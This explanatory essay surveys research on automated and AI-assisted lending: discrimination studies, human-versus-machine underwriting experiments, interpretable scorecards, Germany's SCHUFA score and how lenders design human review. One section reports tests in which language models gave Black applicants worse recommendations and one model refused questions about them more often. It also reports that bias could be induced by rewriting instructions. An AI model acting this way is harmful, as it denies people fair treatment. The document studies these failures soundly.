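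In their 2019 paper, Bartlett and colleagues were fairly optimistic about algorithms. They reported that fintech lenders discriminated less on price than other lenders did, and not at all in approvals. They also estimated that discrimination by lenders overall caused between 0.74 million and 1.3 million rejections of minority applicants from 2009 to 2015. They were more cautious in the version published in 2022, which estimated that gaps in interest rates between minority and other borrowers cost minority borrowers over $450 million a year. On loans for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, fintech lenders had gaps similar to those of other lenders. On loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, their gaps were smaller, but only for mortgages issued from 2009 to 2015 and for refinancing in 2018 and 2019.

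Automation did not reliably remove the price gap. This may be because pricing software can charge more to people who are less likely to shop around, and can identify them without data on race.

Rejections are harder to study because a lender may know things about an applicant that researchers don't, and rejected applicants have no repayment record on the loan. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* instead compares lenders' decisions with the recommendations of government automated underwriting systems, which do not use race. Minority applicants were less likely to get a favorable recommendation, and observable risk explained most of the gap in denials. Risk factors outside the researchers' data explained at least some of the remaining 1 to 2 percentage points. This makes the 2019 estimate of discriminatory rejections look high, at least for recent years. But the recommendations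 also come from a model, so if the government systems underrate a group, the comparison will miss it.

*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* compares minority borrowers with otherwise identical white borrowers who dealt with the same bank and even the same loan officer. Minority borrowers had worse access to loans but paid almost the same. With automated underwriting, the gaps in access were smaller and the gaps in cost slightly larger. Lenders don't choose at random which loans to automate, so this is only a correlation, but it fits the other studies. Taking decisions away from staff seems to help minority applicants get loans, but to do less to reduce what they pay.

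### Auto loans assigned at random

In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) addressed the selective-labels problem more simply. They studied an auto lending experiment that randomly assigned each application to a human or machine underwriter. Because both received a similar mix of applicants, the researchers could compare the loans each one approved without knowing how the declined applicants would have repaid.

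The machine's loans made 10.2% more profit and defaulted 6.8% less often than loans underwritten by people. If 100 in 1,000 of the people's loans defaulted, about 93 in 1,000 of the machine's would. People and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on risky and complex loans, the kinds lenders usually refer to people. People also did worse near thresholds where underwriters' interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's, for example because the underwriter wanted a deal to go through.

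This counts against the invented lender's practice of sending close cases to officers, at least where the officers have no new facts. It is less clear that borrowers gained. The 2020 working paper by Jansen and colleagues, which puts the sample at 140,000 applications, reports that the machine's loans also carried higher interest rates, so some of the extra profit may have come from borrowers paying more. The main results concern profit and default, and a lender could improve both while widening the gap between groups.

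The experiment also combines two of the changes that automation can bring. The machine had no personal stake in a deal, and it could weigh many factors at once while underwriters worked from simplified guidelines. Discussing the paper, Indarte (2021) raised both better incentives and better information processing as possible explanations. If incentives explain most of the gain, a lender could get much of it by changing how it pays its staff.

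### Lenders who could adjust the machine

Another experiment, reported in *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), gave some lenders more discretion. The researchers worked with a company that supplies machine-generated credit models to trade creditors, businesses that let their customers pay later. The company's model recommended a credit line for each customer, and the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider to adjust it. According to Sutherland's (2021) summary in *Technology is changing lending*, late payments fell more and orders were bigger after lenders departed from the recommended line.

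Selective labels matter less here because a supplier adjusts credit month by month. A customer whose credit line shrinks can still buy something, so the supplier continues to see how she pays, whereas a lender gets no repayment data on an applicant it declines.

The result seems to contradict the auto-loan experiment, but the people in the two studies probably knew different things, since a supplier has often dealt with a customer for years. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation with data from a fintech company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers decide after seeing an AI recommendation. Officers added more profit beyond the recommendations when they used more "soft information", meaning facts that are hard to express as numbers, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. A discussion of the paper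 lists examples from officers' written comments, such as business prospects, family support, referrals, and explanations of lawsuits or cash flow.

More profit doesn't make these decisions fairer. An officer who considers family support or a referral may predict repayment better and still favor applicants with well-off relatives or friends who already borrow from the company. Even if this information is predictive, a reviewer would have to decide whether its effect on a group was justified.

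In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Arizona State University researcher Tian Lu described a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when he encouraged them to question AI recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. Disagreeing with the AI sometimes helped both lender and borrower. These results are more encouraging than those of the Joint Research Centre's experiment with bankers.

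### Automated lending in India

Lenders on an Indian peer-to-peer platform, where individuals lend their own money to strangers, became fairer when they deferred to an automated adviser. *How costly are cultural biases?*, by D'Acunto, Ghosh and Rossi, compares the loans that the same lenders made with and without the adviser. Without it, lenders were more likely to choose borrowers of their own ethnicity. This cost them money, with defaults 8% higher and returns 7.3 percentage points lower.

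The researchers needed repayment records only for loans that the lenders had made, because a lender who lowers her standards for her own group takes on weaker borrowers, whose loans perform worse. Risky borrowers at the margin of the favored groups account for most of the losses. The method can't show how the people a lender passed over would have repaid.

The adviser reduced lending to high-risk borrowers from the lender's own group. Lenders hardly ever overrode it when it matched them with people they had avoided before. D'Acunto and colleagues therefore think the lenders had held mistaken beliefs about the groups they avoided, rather than consciously disliking them. A lender who disliked a group would presumably have rejected the matches. According to Kabir (2023), who discussed the paper at a conference, the data include the date each lender switched the tool on. Lenders chose that date,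 so something else in their lives may have changed at the same time. They were also private investors, with less training than bank officers and no examiner to answer to.

### A better formula can help groups unequally

To isolate the effect of a more complex model, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, predicted default on American mortgages with both traditional and machine-learning models. They then simulated how a simple credit market would respond to each set of predictions, without changing any real lending decisions.

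Machine learning predicted better, and approvals would probably rise for every group. But Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain than others, and their average interest rates could go up.

A better model can do this even when its data contain no hint of race. Suppose an old model gives 200 applicants, 100 from each of two groups, the same 9% chance of default. The lender's limit is 10%, so it approves them all. A new model uses the same facts but separates 120 safer applicants, at 5%, from 80 riskier ones, at 15%. The average is still 9%. If 70 of the safer applicants belong to the first group and 50 to the second, the lender now approves only those 120. It no longer makes loans that lose money on average, but the first group gets 30 fewer loans and the second gets 50 fewer.

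Fuster and colleagues attribute most of the increase in the interest rate gap to flexibility, the model's ability to find finer patterns in the facts it has. They attribute less of it to triangulation, in which the model combines permitted facts to reconstruct an excluded one such as race. A lender that only removes close substitutes for race would therefore leave most of the increase in place.

The simulation has a selective-labels problem because its models were trained on mortgages that lenders had granted. Its predictions about people whom lenders used to decline depend on the assumption that they would repay like approved borrowers with similar files.

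None of these studies isolates the effect of new data. The student lender Earnest's use of college default rates shows how an added fact can hurt some groups, while bank balances might help someone with little credit history. A lender that wants new facts from letters or bank statements may now use a language model to read them.

### Language models as underwriters

Developers train large language models to generate text, not to predict loan repayment. In the first tests with mortgages, these models treated Black applicants worse. For *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 real applications from 2022 and changed only the stated race and credit score. In April 2024 they asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. It recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants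 than for otherwise identical white applicants, and it recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher.

Seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also recommended higher rates for Black applicants, though Meta's models approved almost everyone. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every question about white applicants but only 74% of those about Black applicants.

No lender should tell a model an applicant's race, so the researchers also tried replacing the stated race with names that most people associate with one race. The approval gap shrank to 1.3 percentage points and the interest rate gap to 0.10 percentage points. When they kept the stated race but told the model to "use no bias", the approval gap disappeared and the rate gap fell by about 60%.

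Bowen and colleagues then compared the model's suggestions with repayment on 1,000 mortgages, and presented the results in January 2026. Black and white borrowers fell behind at similar rates. But when given the borrowers' race, the model suggested interest rates about 0.43 percentage points higher for Black borrowers with the same credit score and debts. Higher risk among Black borrowers therefore can't explain the difference. Lenders had approved all 1,000 loans, so the comparison can't show how the model would price loans for people they had turned away.

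Those models are now more than two years old, and later tests have produced conflicting results. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) reports that several open-source models gave minority applicants fewer approvals or worse terms for identical finances, with gaps larger than those in historical lending data. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name sounded Black or white. It approved both groups at the same rate and with the same confidence. They confirmed their main findings on models from Meta and Alibaba.

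Tripathy and Buckmann then looked inside the models and found that their internal calculations still differed by the race that the name suggested. By amplifying that difference partway through the calculation, they could reverse nearly all decisions of some kinds. They could also make the model biased by rewriting its instructions, without asking for a biased result. A lender's ordinary edits are less likely to introduce bias than a deliberate search, but the finding is a good reason to repeat a fairness test whenever the instructions change. Tripathy and Buckmann also note that language models usually predict credit risk less well than established models when the facts are already in a table.

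Two papers from the autumn of 2026 show how much the result can depend on the test. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports no difference between demographic groups large enough for its tests to detect in a range of decisions, but the models' verdicts changed with the wording and position of the material. This weakens the argument that a system should decide because it gives identical files identical answers. A scorecard does, but a language model may answer differently if the lender rephrases the question. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026), whose tests include a $10,000 consumer loan, has a title that describes a pattern opposite to the one Bowen and colleagues found. A correction that suited the models of 2024 could therefore be wrong for later ones.

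Approval rates may also fail to show where a group is disadvantaged. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) simulates lending by several cooperating AI agents, including a credit analyst, a risk officer and a borrower advocate, and tracks whether a group's disadvantage arises in scoring, scrutiny, approval or later review. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents for mortgage applications, gives an example of unequal scrutiny. The researchers added a payment to an applicant's bank statement and varied only the sender's name. Seven models classed the payment as foreign in 15.7% of cases when the name was English and in 52.9% when it was Arabic, Hindi or Chinese, even when those names were written in the Latin alphabet. A loan officer who saw the flag might ask that applicant for more documents, with no reason to suspect that the name had caused the flag.

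## What interpretable models cost and whether explanations help reviewers

A lender that gives up a black-box model may approve more people who default and turn away more who would have repaid. Rudin expects this loss of accuracy to be small or nonexistent for credit records, and researchers have compared enough models to test this. Her argument also depends on a separate assumption, that reviewers judge better when they can see how the model reached its answer.

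### The FICO challenge

In 2018 the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), whose credit score is the most widely used in the United States, held a public competition for explainable credit models. It supplied about 10,000 applications for home equity lines of credit, which let homeowners borrow against their houses. Each came with 23 facts from credit bureau records. Teams had to predict who would fall 90 days behind on payments within two years and explain their predictions.

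*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes the model Rudin's group entered, which needed no separate explanation. The model sorts the 23 facts into ten themes, such as late payments or length of credit history. A small scorecard for each theme produces a probability of default, and the model then weighs the ten probabilities to get a single one. The designers also ruled out absurd results, so that a longer credit history, for instance, can never raise the predicted risk.

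*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compares models by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model rates a borrower who defaulted as riskier than one who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect, and a difference of 0.01 is usually called one point. The interpretable model scored 0.806, while the best boosted trees (an ensemble that adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors) and the best neural network each scored 0.800. Scores varied by about 0.025 between test runs, so a difference of 0.006 is a tie.

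Preparing the data mattered more than choosing the model. Logistic regression, the method behind most traditional scorecards, scored 0.771 on the raw data. It scored 0.801 once each variable was divided into ranges, and no black-box model scored higher.

Another team won first place for its explanations with an even simpler model. According to *AI Explainability 360* (2021), the model had only two rules with three conditions each and was right 72% of the time, against about 74% for the best model of any kind. But when Chen and colleagues tested the same method, it ranked applicants poorly, with an AUC of 0.621. A lender that wants to move its cutoff needs a good ranking, so two rules would not be enough.

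The data may have favored simple models. FICO had already reduced each credit report to 23 meaningful variables, and about half of the borrowers defaulted, far more than an ordinary lender would see. A complex model has more patterns to find in 500 raw variables than in 23 prepared ones.

### Newer comparisons

Broader comparisons have tended to favor complex models. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which ensembles scored three to five AUC points higher than the industry's standard scorecard method. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 sets of default data. Two new models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, performed best on average.

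Unlike a tree ensemble, these models come already trained on large numbers of mostly artificial tables. The lender supplies its past borrowers, with their outcomes, alongside the new applicants, and the model makes its predictions without further training. The models' lead was largest when there were few past loans or few defaults. A lender launching a new product is in that position, so it may give up the most by insisting on a scorecard. It would also find these models especially hard to follow, because they contain no points or trees fitted to its own loans.

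Interpretable models have improved too. One newer type, the explainable boosting machine, learns a separate curve for each fact and adds up the results, sometimes with a few terms for pairs of facts. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which this model performed about as well as XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees. *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) uses boosting to build a table of points that a person can add by hand. It reports little loss of accuracy in many cases, though its tests were not specific to credit. Baesens and colleagues note that researchers often build interpretable credit models without losing much accuracy.

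The loss in accuracy therefore depends on which interpretable model the lender would use. A carefully built additive model may predict as well as boosted trees, or nearly as well. An old scorecard that uses only a few facts could do several points worse, and the newest black-box models may widen the gap again.

### What a few points mean in loans

Suppose the invented lender has 10,000 applicants a month, 1,000 of whom would default, and it approves the 6,000 with the best scores. If the scores of defaulters and of repayers each follow a bell curve of the same width, the lender would approve about 270 of the defaulters using a model with an AUC of 0.75, and about 220 using one with an AUC of 0.79.

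The better model replaces 50 borrowers who default with 50 who repay. Each swap saves the lender a $4,500 loss and earns it $500, so four AUC points are worth about $250,000 a month. The change also matters to applicants, since 50 people who would have repaid now get loans. By the same calculation, the gap between 0.800 and 0.806 in the FICO test amounts to about eight defaults in 6,000 loans.

AUC can also be misleading because it averages over the whole ranking. A model might gain two points by sorting the very worst applicants more precisely, which wouldn't help a lender that would decline them all anyway. A lender should therefore compare models by their defaults at its own cutoff.

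### When a ban on complex models backfires

Even if a black box predicts better, a regulator may worry about how the lender uses it. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) analyzes this as a game between the two. The lender wants the most accurate score. The regulator wants something slightly different, such as a smaller gap between groups, but it can't process a model with hundreds of inputs. It sees only a linear regression that summarizes how the model's scores move with a few chosen variables.

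The regulator can either ban every model it cannot fully understand or allow any model and dictate what a summary of it must look like. A ban leaves a formula with a few variables, which the regulator controls completely. Under the second option, the lender has to meet the targets for the summary but is free to choose everything the summary leaves out. For example, the regulator could require that scores not fall, on average, as a college's default rate rises, but it would not notice if the model penalized certain combinations of address and job.

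Call the score the lender would choose L and the score the regulator would choose R. For any score, a few variables capture part of it and leave an average squared error. Allowing complex models is better for the regulator when:

error(L − R) < error(R)

The left side is the part of the disagreement between the two that the audit misses. The right side is the part of the regulator's ideal score, R, that a simple formula misses. Suppose the two disagree only about the college default rate, and the error is 0.001 for the audit and 0.020 for the formula. The regulator's loss would then be 20 times as large under the ban as under the audit. A ban is better if the disagreement is large and spread over many facts that the summary leaves out, or if a simple formula can reproduce R almost perfectly.

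That last condition is close to Rudin's claim about credit records. If she is right that scorecards predict as well as black boxes, error(R) is small and banning black boxes reduces accuracy only slightly. The theory does not contradict her, because it does not specify the size of the loss, which has to be measured.

Sometimes the regulator and the lender differ only about which borrowers matter most. For example, the regulator might care especially about first-time borrowers. A complex model then causes no conflict if it is flexible enough to be accurate for everyone. A simple model has to compromise on accuracy between groups, and the regulator and the lender would disagree about how.

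The choice of variables in the summary also matters. Many explanation tools pick the variables that best describe the model's overall behavior, which Blattner and colleagues call the agnostic approach. They show that a targeted audit, which picks the variables that best predict the disagreement, does better. If the regulator is concerned about a racial gap, it should watch the variables most closely related to race, even if others matter more to the score. In their test, only the targeted audit picked the average limit on a person's credit cards.

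The test used about 300,000 credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012, with 518 variables for each. The lender's model, a set of boosted trees, approved anyone whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 85%. The simple alternative was a linear regression on five variables, and each audit also used five. None of the models used race directly.

| What the regulator allows | Approval gap between majority and minority applicants (percentage points) | Average squared error of predictions |
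|---|---|---|
| Any model, no audit | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Any model, agnostic audit | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Any model, targeted audit | 0.04 | 0.1031 |
| Five-variable model, lender's choice | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Five-variable model, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 0.1142 |

Both audited models were more accurate than either five-variable model and had smaller approval gaps. But the audits reduced accuracy, and the targeted one eliminated more than half of the unrestricted model's accuracy advantage over the lender's five-variable model.

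A second test compares the five-variable model with the complex model in a lending case where the regulator worried about a recession. In good times, the complex model approved 53% of the people who went on to default and 90% of those who repaid, while the five-variable model approved 63% and 88%. If 100 of 1,000 applicants would default, the five-variable model accepts about 10 more defaulters and 13 fewer good borrowers, which would cost the invented lender roughly $50,000. These figures rest partly on the assumption that a group of recently rejected applicants would all have repaid in good times.

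A five-variable regression is a weak baseline. The results are good evidence against forcing lenders to use very simple formulas, but they don't show that an audited black box would beat the kind of well-built interpretable model Rudin proposes. The scorecard in the FICO challenge used 23 variables, and an ordinary regression matched the black boxes once those variables were divided into ranges.

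The audit also needs someone willing to run it. The federal agencies that examine American lenders have dropped indirect discrimination from their reviews, so the job would fall to a state or to a lender's own fair-lending team. The auditor must know or estimate each applicant's group, and changing how a model treats certain variables to raise one group's scores could invite a claim of direct discrimination. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) distinguishes checks before training, after training but before launch, and after launch. The audit in the test happens at the second stage, so a regulator that waits for complaints would be too late to use it.

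### Whether reasons help a reviewer

An audit of this kind helps whoever supervises the whole system. A loan officer reviewing one file needs different help, and the FICO challenge tested only part of it. According to *AI Explainability 360*, FICO showed data scientists the explanations without the model's predictions and asked them to work out the predictions. The two-rule model scored highest. Its designers suggest that people who work with a model, particularly under time pressure, may prefer one like it.

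A reviewer who can predict a model's decisions may still miss its errors. An officer who knows the invented lender's scorecard by heart would correctly predict that it declines the woman with 105 points. To find the missing limit, the officer would still have to look at the woman's card statement, and seeing the scorecard's reasons may not prompt that check. In the laboratory experiment that Walter co-authored, explaining an algorithm did not improve people's decisions on average.

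The reasons given for a decision can also mislead an officer. In boosted trees, the effect of an applicant's card use may depend on the rest of her file, so the lender has to choose a comparison group before it can say how much card use mattered. That group could be people who passed, or people whose records match hers in every other respect. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) finds that the leading reason can change with the comparison.

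Suppose two comparisons explain the same decline by the same model, but one lists card use first and the other lists length of employment first. An officer with 19 minutes will probably check the first reason. She will find the missing limit if that reason is card use, but if it is length of employment, she will only confirm a start date that was already correct.

The reasons given for a decision can be accurate but leave out what matters. Chen and colleagues give the example of a lender's model that rejects one person for having too many accounts but approves another with just as many. The later paper by the same group quotes messages in which a credit bureau praises a customer for using little credit but warns her that she has too few accounts, so she can't tell whether to borrow more or less.

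A scorecard's fixed points make recurring errors in the record easier to spot. An officer who sees 25 files a day will soon learn that a missing limit lowers the score by 20 points, and can look for the same error in other files. If the penalty varies from file to file, she may take much longer to notice the pattern. Fixed points don't give her the same help in spotting weights that are unfair to a group.

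### SCHUFA's published score

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, introduced a score on 17 March 2026 that people can add up themselves, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. SCHUFA was the company in the 2023 judgment on automated scoring, and it holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country. The new score uses 12 criteria instead of about 100 and replaces a general score and six industry-specific scores.

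mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* lists the criteria and the most points each can earn:

| Criterion | Most points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Payment problems | 264 | None on record |
| Inquiries and new contracts for bank accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 117 | None |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 99 | None or one |
| Time at current address | 94 | 20 years or more |
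| Age of oldest credit card | 81 | 15 years or more |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 69 | 20 years or more |
| Installment loans taken out, past 12 months | 66 | None |
| Longest remaining term of an installment loan | 61 | No loan, or a short one |
| Mortgage | 55 | Having one |
| Identity check | 38 | Completed |
| Age of newest credit line | 36 | Two years or more, or no credit line |
| Status of installment loans | 19 | Repaid as agreed |

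The maximums add up to 999. A score of 776 or more counts as excellent, 709 to 775 as good and 642 to 708 as acceptable. SCHUFA puts about 62% of people in the top class. About 8% of people have an unresolved payment problem and get no score.

Anyone can now see what SCHUFA's score rewards. Suppose a woman moved to Germany last year and has paid every bill on time, but has a new address, bank account and credit card, and no mortgage. If those four criteria earn her nothing, she can reach at most 700 points, two classes below the top. Age matters in a similar way, since hardly anyone under 33 can have held a credit card for 15 years. SCHUFA gives up to 94 points for time at an address, and Germany's new ban on scoring address data may or may not cover that criterion.

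A black box with the same tendencies would be much harder to criticize. *Neuer Schufa Score* objects that an open formula shows how SCHUFA calculates the score but not whether the result is fair.

The change is also less complete than it first appeared. At the launch, Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (2026) reported that consumers and companies would see the same value for the first time. Only about a quarter of the companies that had used the industry scores had switched by then, and the rest have until the end of 2028. In September 2026, NDR and Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that SCHUFA still ran other models, including a separate mortgage score (summarized in Hesse, *Neuer Schufa-Score*, 2026). Companies can also get additional credit data on request. SCHUFA denied that it lacks transparency (Rhein-Zeitung, *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz*, 2026).

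These other models matter to an applicant because she could add up her 12 criteria, find no mistake, and still be refused a mortgage over a score she has never seen. An officer reviewing the refusal would have to know which score the bank bought.

If SCHUFA's mortgage lenders want more than the 12 criteria, they may think the simple score predicts less well for large loans. Testing this would require comparing the AUC, or the related Gini coefficient, of the old and new scores for the same borrowers, with separate figures for groups such as young people and recent immigrants. Since November, German law has entitled people to ask how informative their score is. An answer that covered only the new score would not show whether dropping some 90 criteria made it less predictive, or by how much.

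## What a reviewer needs in order to change a lending decision

An officer who understands a score still can't correct a decision if the file never reaches her, or if she has two minutes to read it and no authority to disagree. The lender has to decide in advance which cases go to a person and what that person may do with them. European bank rules leave much of this to the lender. The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on Loan Origination and Monitoring* (2020) let banks use automatic models such as scorecards for small loans if the models meet governance requirements, so a person need not see every file.

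### Six reasons to bring in a person

The simplest reason to review a decision is that the applicant asks. Suppose a man with 118 points writes to the invented lender that he doesn't understand why it declined him. He gives no grounds, and the lender should not demand any, because he can't know which facts lowered his score until someone tells him. For consumer loans in the EU, his request alone is enough.

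When information used in a decision conflicts, a person should check it even if no one has complained. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of a welfare system that finds income records in conflict with what someone declared. The paper, by technology staff at the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, recommends that the system alert a person and, if necessary, hand over the case. If a loan applicant declares $4,000 a month and her employer confirms $3,400, she may have a second job. A loan officer can find out with a phone call, correct the figure if it is wrong and run the score again, without forming any opinion of the applicant.

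Some applicants resemble few of the borrowers the model learned from. Suppose a nurse who arrived from the Philippines last year applies, and only 12 of the lender's 200,000 past borrowers had a similar history. Her score will look as precise as anyone else's. The European Union paper warns that a system may decide such a case itself even when it detects high uncertainty, unless its designers gave it a way to refer the case to a person. The lender could, for instance, refer anyone who resembles fewer than 50 past borrowers. The loan officer has also seen few such applicants, so her hunch is unreliable, but she can ask for a credit report from the Philippines.

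A score near the cutoff is a weaker reason for review than it seems. The invented lender expects zero profit on a loan at its limit, a 10% chance of default. It would earn $50 on average from an applicant at 9% and lose $50 on average on one at 11%, so it gains little from an officer who only rereads the file. The decision matters much more to the applicant, and a small correction to her record could reverse it. The officer should therefore check the facts that carry the most points instead of guessing whether 128 is close enough to 130.

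A reviewer may also need a fact that the model does not use. Suppose a man earns $2,800 a month and, with the new loan, would pay $1,000 a month toward his debts, or 36% of his income. Of that, $300 goes to a car loan with two payments left, but the lender's affordability rule ignores end dates. An officer who notices that the car loan is ending can use 25%, the borrower's ratio for the last 34 months of the 36-month loan.

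The last reason is that the system is malfunctioning. Suppose a software update makes the system treat a blank employment-length field as zero years, and the approval rate drops from 60% to 54% in a week. With 2,500 applications a week, chance alone would rarely move the rate by more than three points. Whoever supervises the system should suspend automatic declines, find the fault and rescore everyone it affected. Open Risk Manual's *Technology-enabled innovation for credit granting*, a wiki page that reproduces part of the EBA guidelines, includes a duty to monitor a model continuously and act in good time if it deviates from expected behavior.

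These triggers still miss an applicant whose file looks ordinary and who never complains. The lender can review a random sample of declines, but the European Union paper notes that sampling finds errors only after the decision has taken effect and doesn't help people outside the sample. It suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

### What the reviewer needs

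*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) breaks oversight into steps that can each fail. The information has to be available, and the reviewer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The reviewer must then be able to act, and acting must be feasible in the circumstances. In the case of the woman whose card company reported no limit, the officer's screen has to show the blank box, not just the 90% card use that the model calculated from it. The officer has to notice the blank and know that it lowers the applicant's score. The officer then needs permission to rely on a card statement, and time to ask for one.

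A reviewer may need more than formal authority to change a decision. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but according to the European Union paper, some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. A lender should write down what an officer can do alone. For example, she might correct a record and rescore the applicant, or approve a loan of up to $10,000 below the cutoff if she has a document to support it, but pass anything else to a senior colleague. The EBA guidelines, as reproduced in Open Risk Manual's *Creditworthiness Assessment Model*, expect lenders to have quantitative limits and procedures for overrides and escalation.

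Training should show reviewers cases in which the system was wrong. The European Union paper recommends this and cites research in which direct exposure to failures reduced automation bias. The invented lender could train new officers on 20 old files with known errors, such as a missing limit or a debt that belonged to someone with the same name. Officers also need to stay in practice. Gaube and colleagues worry that people lose the expertise to oversee a system as it takes over their work. An officer who sees only scores from 120 to 139 may forget what an ordinary good file looks like, so the lender could include a few of those.

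The European Union paper suggests that, where time allows, reviewers record their own decision before they see the system's. The officer would read the file, write "approve" or "decline", then open the score and explain any difference. This protects her from following the score, but she also needs facts the model didn't have, such as a card statement. If the lender needs explanations of the score, the EBA guidelines ask it to consider an interpretable model but do not require one.

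Finally, she needs protection from blame for disagreeing with the system. If she approves someone below the cutoff who then defaults, the loss appears next to her name, but nobody finds out if she confirms the decline of someone who would have repaid. If she approves 20 people below the cutoff, after checks that put each one's chance of default at 10%, there is an 88% chance that at least one will default. A manager who reprimands officers for every default will therefore eventually reprimand nearly all of them for reasonable decisions. He should judge their overrides in batches instead.

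Speed targets can also discourage disagreement. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but many processed them without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy, according to the European Union paper.

### What the reviews cost

Suppose a proper review takes 20 minutes, a reviewer has 150 working hours a month, and each hour costs the lender $40.

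| What people review | Files a month | Hours | Reviewers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every application | 10,000 | 3,333 | 22.2 | $133,000 |
| Every automatic decline | 3,000 | 1,000 | 6.7 | $40,000 |
| Referrals near the cutoff | 1,000 | 333 | 2.2 | $13,300 |
| Requests from applicants | 150 | 50 | 0.3 | $2,000 |

The lender's two officers have 300 hours between them, slightly less than the referrals alone require. If the lender adds 150 requests and 300 files with conflicting or unusual data, it has 1,450 files and needs 3.2 reviewers. It could hire someone, or it could narrow the referral band from 120–139 to 125–134. If scores are spread evenly across the band, narrowing it would remove about 500 files, leaving 950, which two officers can nearly manage. Narrowing the band seems a better use of their time, since nearness to the cutoff is a weak reason for review.

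Reviewing every decline is hard to justify on profit alone. Suppose, as before, that 200 of the 3,000 declined applicants would have been approved if their files had been correct. If each has a 5% chance of default, a loan to one of them earns the lender $250 on average. To cover the $40,000 cost of review, officers would have to find 160 of the 200 and approve no one by mistake. Reviewing the 150 requests would cost $2,000, and correcting the 10 errors among them would earn $2,500. Reading the 6,000 automatic approvals as well would cost another $80,000, which makes sense only if officers can spot future defaulters without turning away many good borrowers. A lender might still pay for wider review because it or its regulator cares about the people it wrongly declines.

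### How to check the overrides

The lender should record every file an officer opens, including those where she agrees with the system. The record should include the score, the recommendation, her decision, her reason and the evidence for it.

The lender can then compare override rates between groups, but only among applicants with similar scores. Suppose officers approve 20% of the files with 125 to 129 points and 5% of those with 120 to 124, in both groups. The first group has 200 files in the higher range and 100 in the lower, so it gets 45 approvals. The second has 100 and 200, so it gets 30. The overall rates are 15% and 10%, even though officers treated applicants with similar scores the same way. Real differences in treatment can also cancel out in the totals. Even a careful comparison won't reveal a fault in the score, so if the scores are too low for the second group, equal override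 rates leave that error in place.

A second reviewer can show how much the decision on a file depends on which officer handles it. The European Union paper describes two arrangements. The second reviewer can see the first decision and confirm or challenge it, or both can decide without knowing the other's answer. Independent review gives the lender a better check because the first judgment doesn't influence the second. Repeating 50 reviews a month would take about 17 hours. If the officers disagree on 15 of the files, chance is playing a large part in who gets a loan. If they agree, they may both be right or may share a prejudice.

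Adding a second reviewer can also make each officer less careful. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring example with two designated overseers and found a risk that responsibility would be spread between them. One officer should therefore remain responsible for the decision, and she shouldn't know which of her files a colleague will review again.

Low-side approvals eventually produce the best evidence, because the lender can see whether those applicants repay. The invented lender's officers approve 70 people below the cutoff each month, or 840 a year. Suppose the model predicted that 14% of them would default. If only 8% do, the officers had useful information that the model lacked. If 14% do, their judgment added nothing, and the lender lost about $168,000 on the loans. The lender should make the same comparison by group. If these loans default at 12% in one group and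 5% in the other, officers may be demanding stronger evidence from the second group, although averages can differ for other reasons. These results take a year or more to arrive. High-side overrides leave no repayment record, so the lender has only the written reasons and the second reviewer to judge them by.

### Testing the reviewers

These checks begin after officers have decided real cases, and some are slow. How often officers agree with a system is quicker to calculate but hard to interpret. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, which could mean that the system is good or that the officers are inattentive.

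Planted errors can help tell these apart. The European Union paper describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray screening at unpredictable moments and tells the screener at once whether she caught them. A lender could mix invented applications into its officers' work, some with a planted error and some without. The error-free files are needed because an officer who overrode everything would catch every error. The applicants should be invented because an error planted in a real person's file might go uncaught and affect the decision on their loan.

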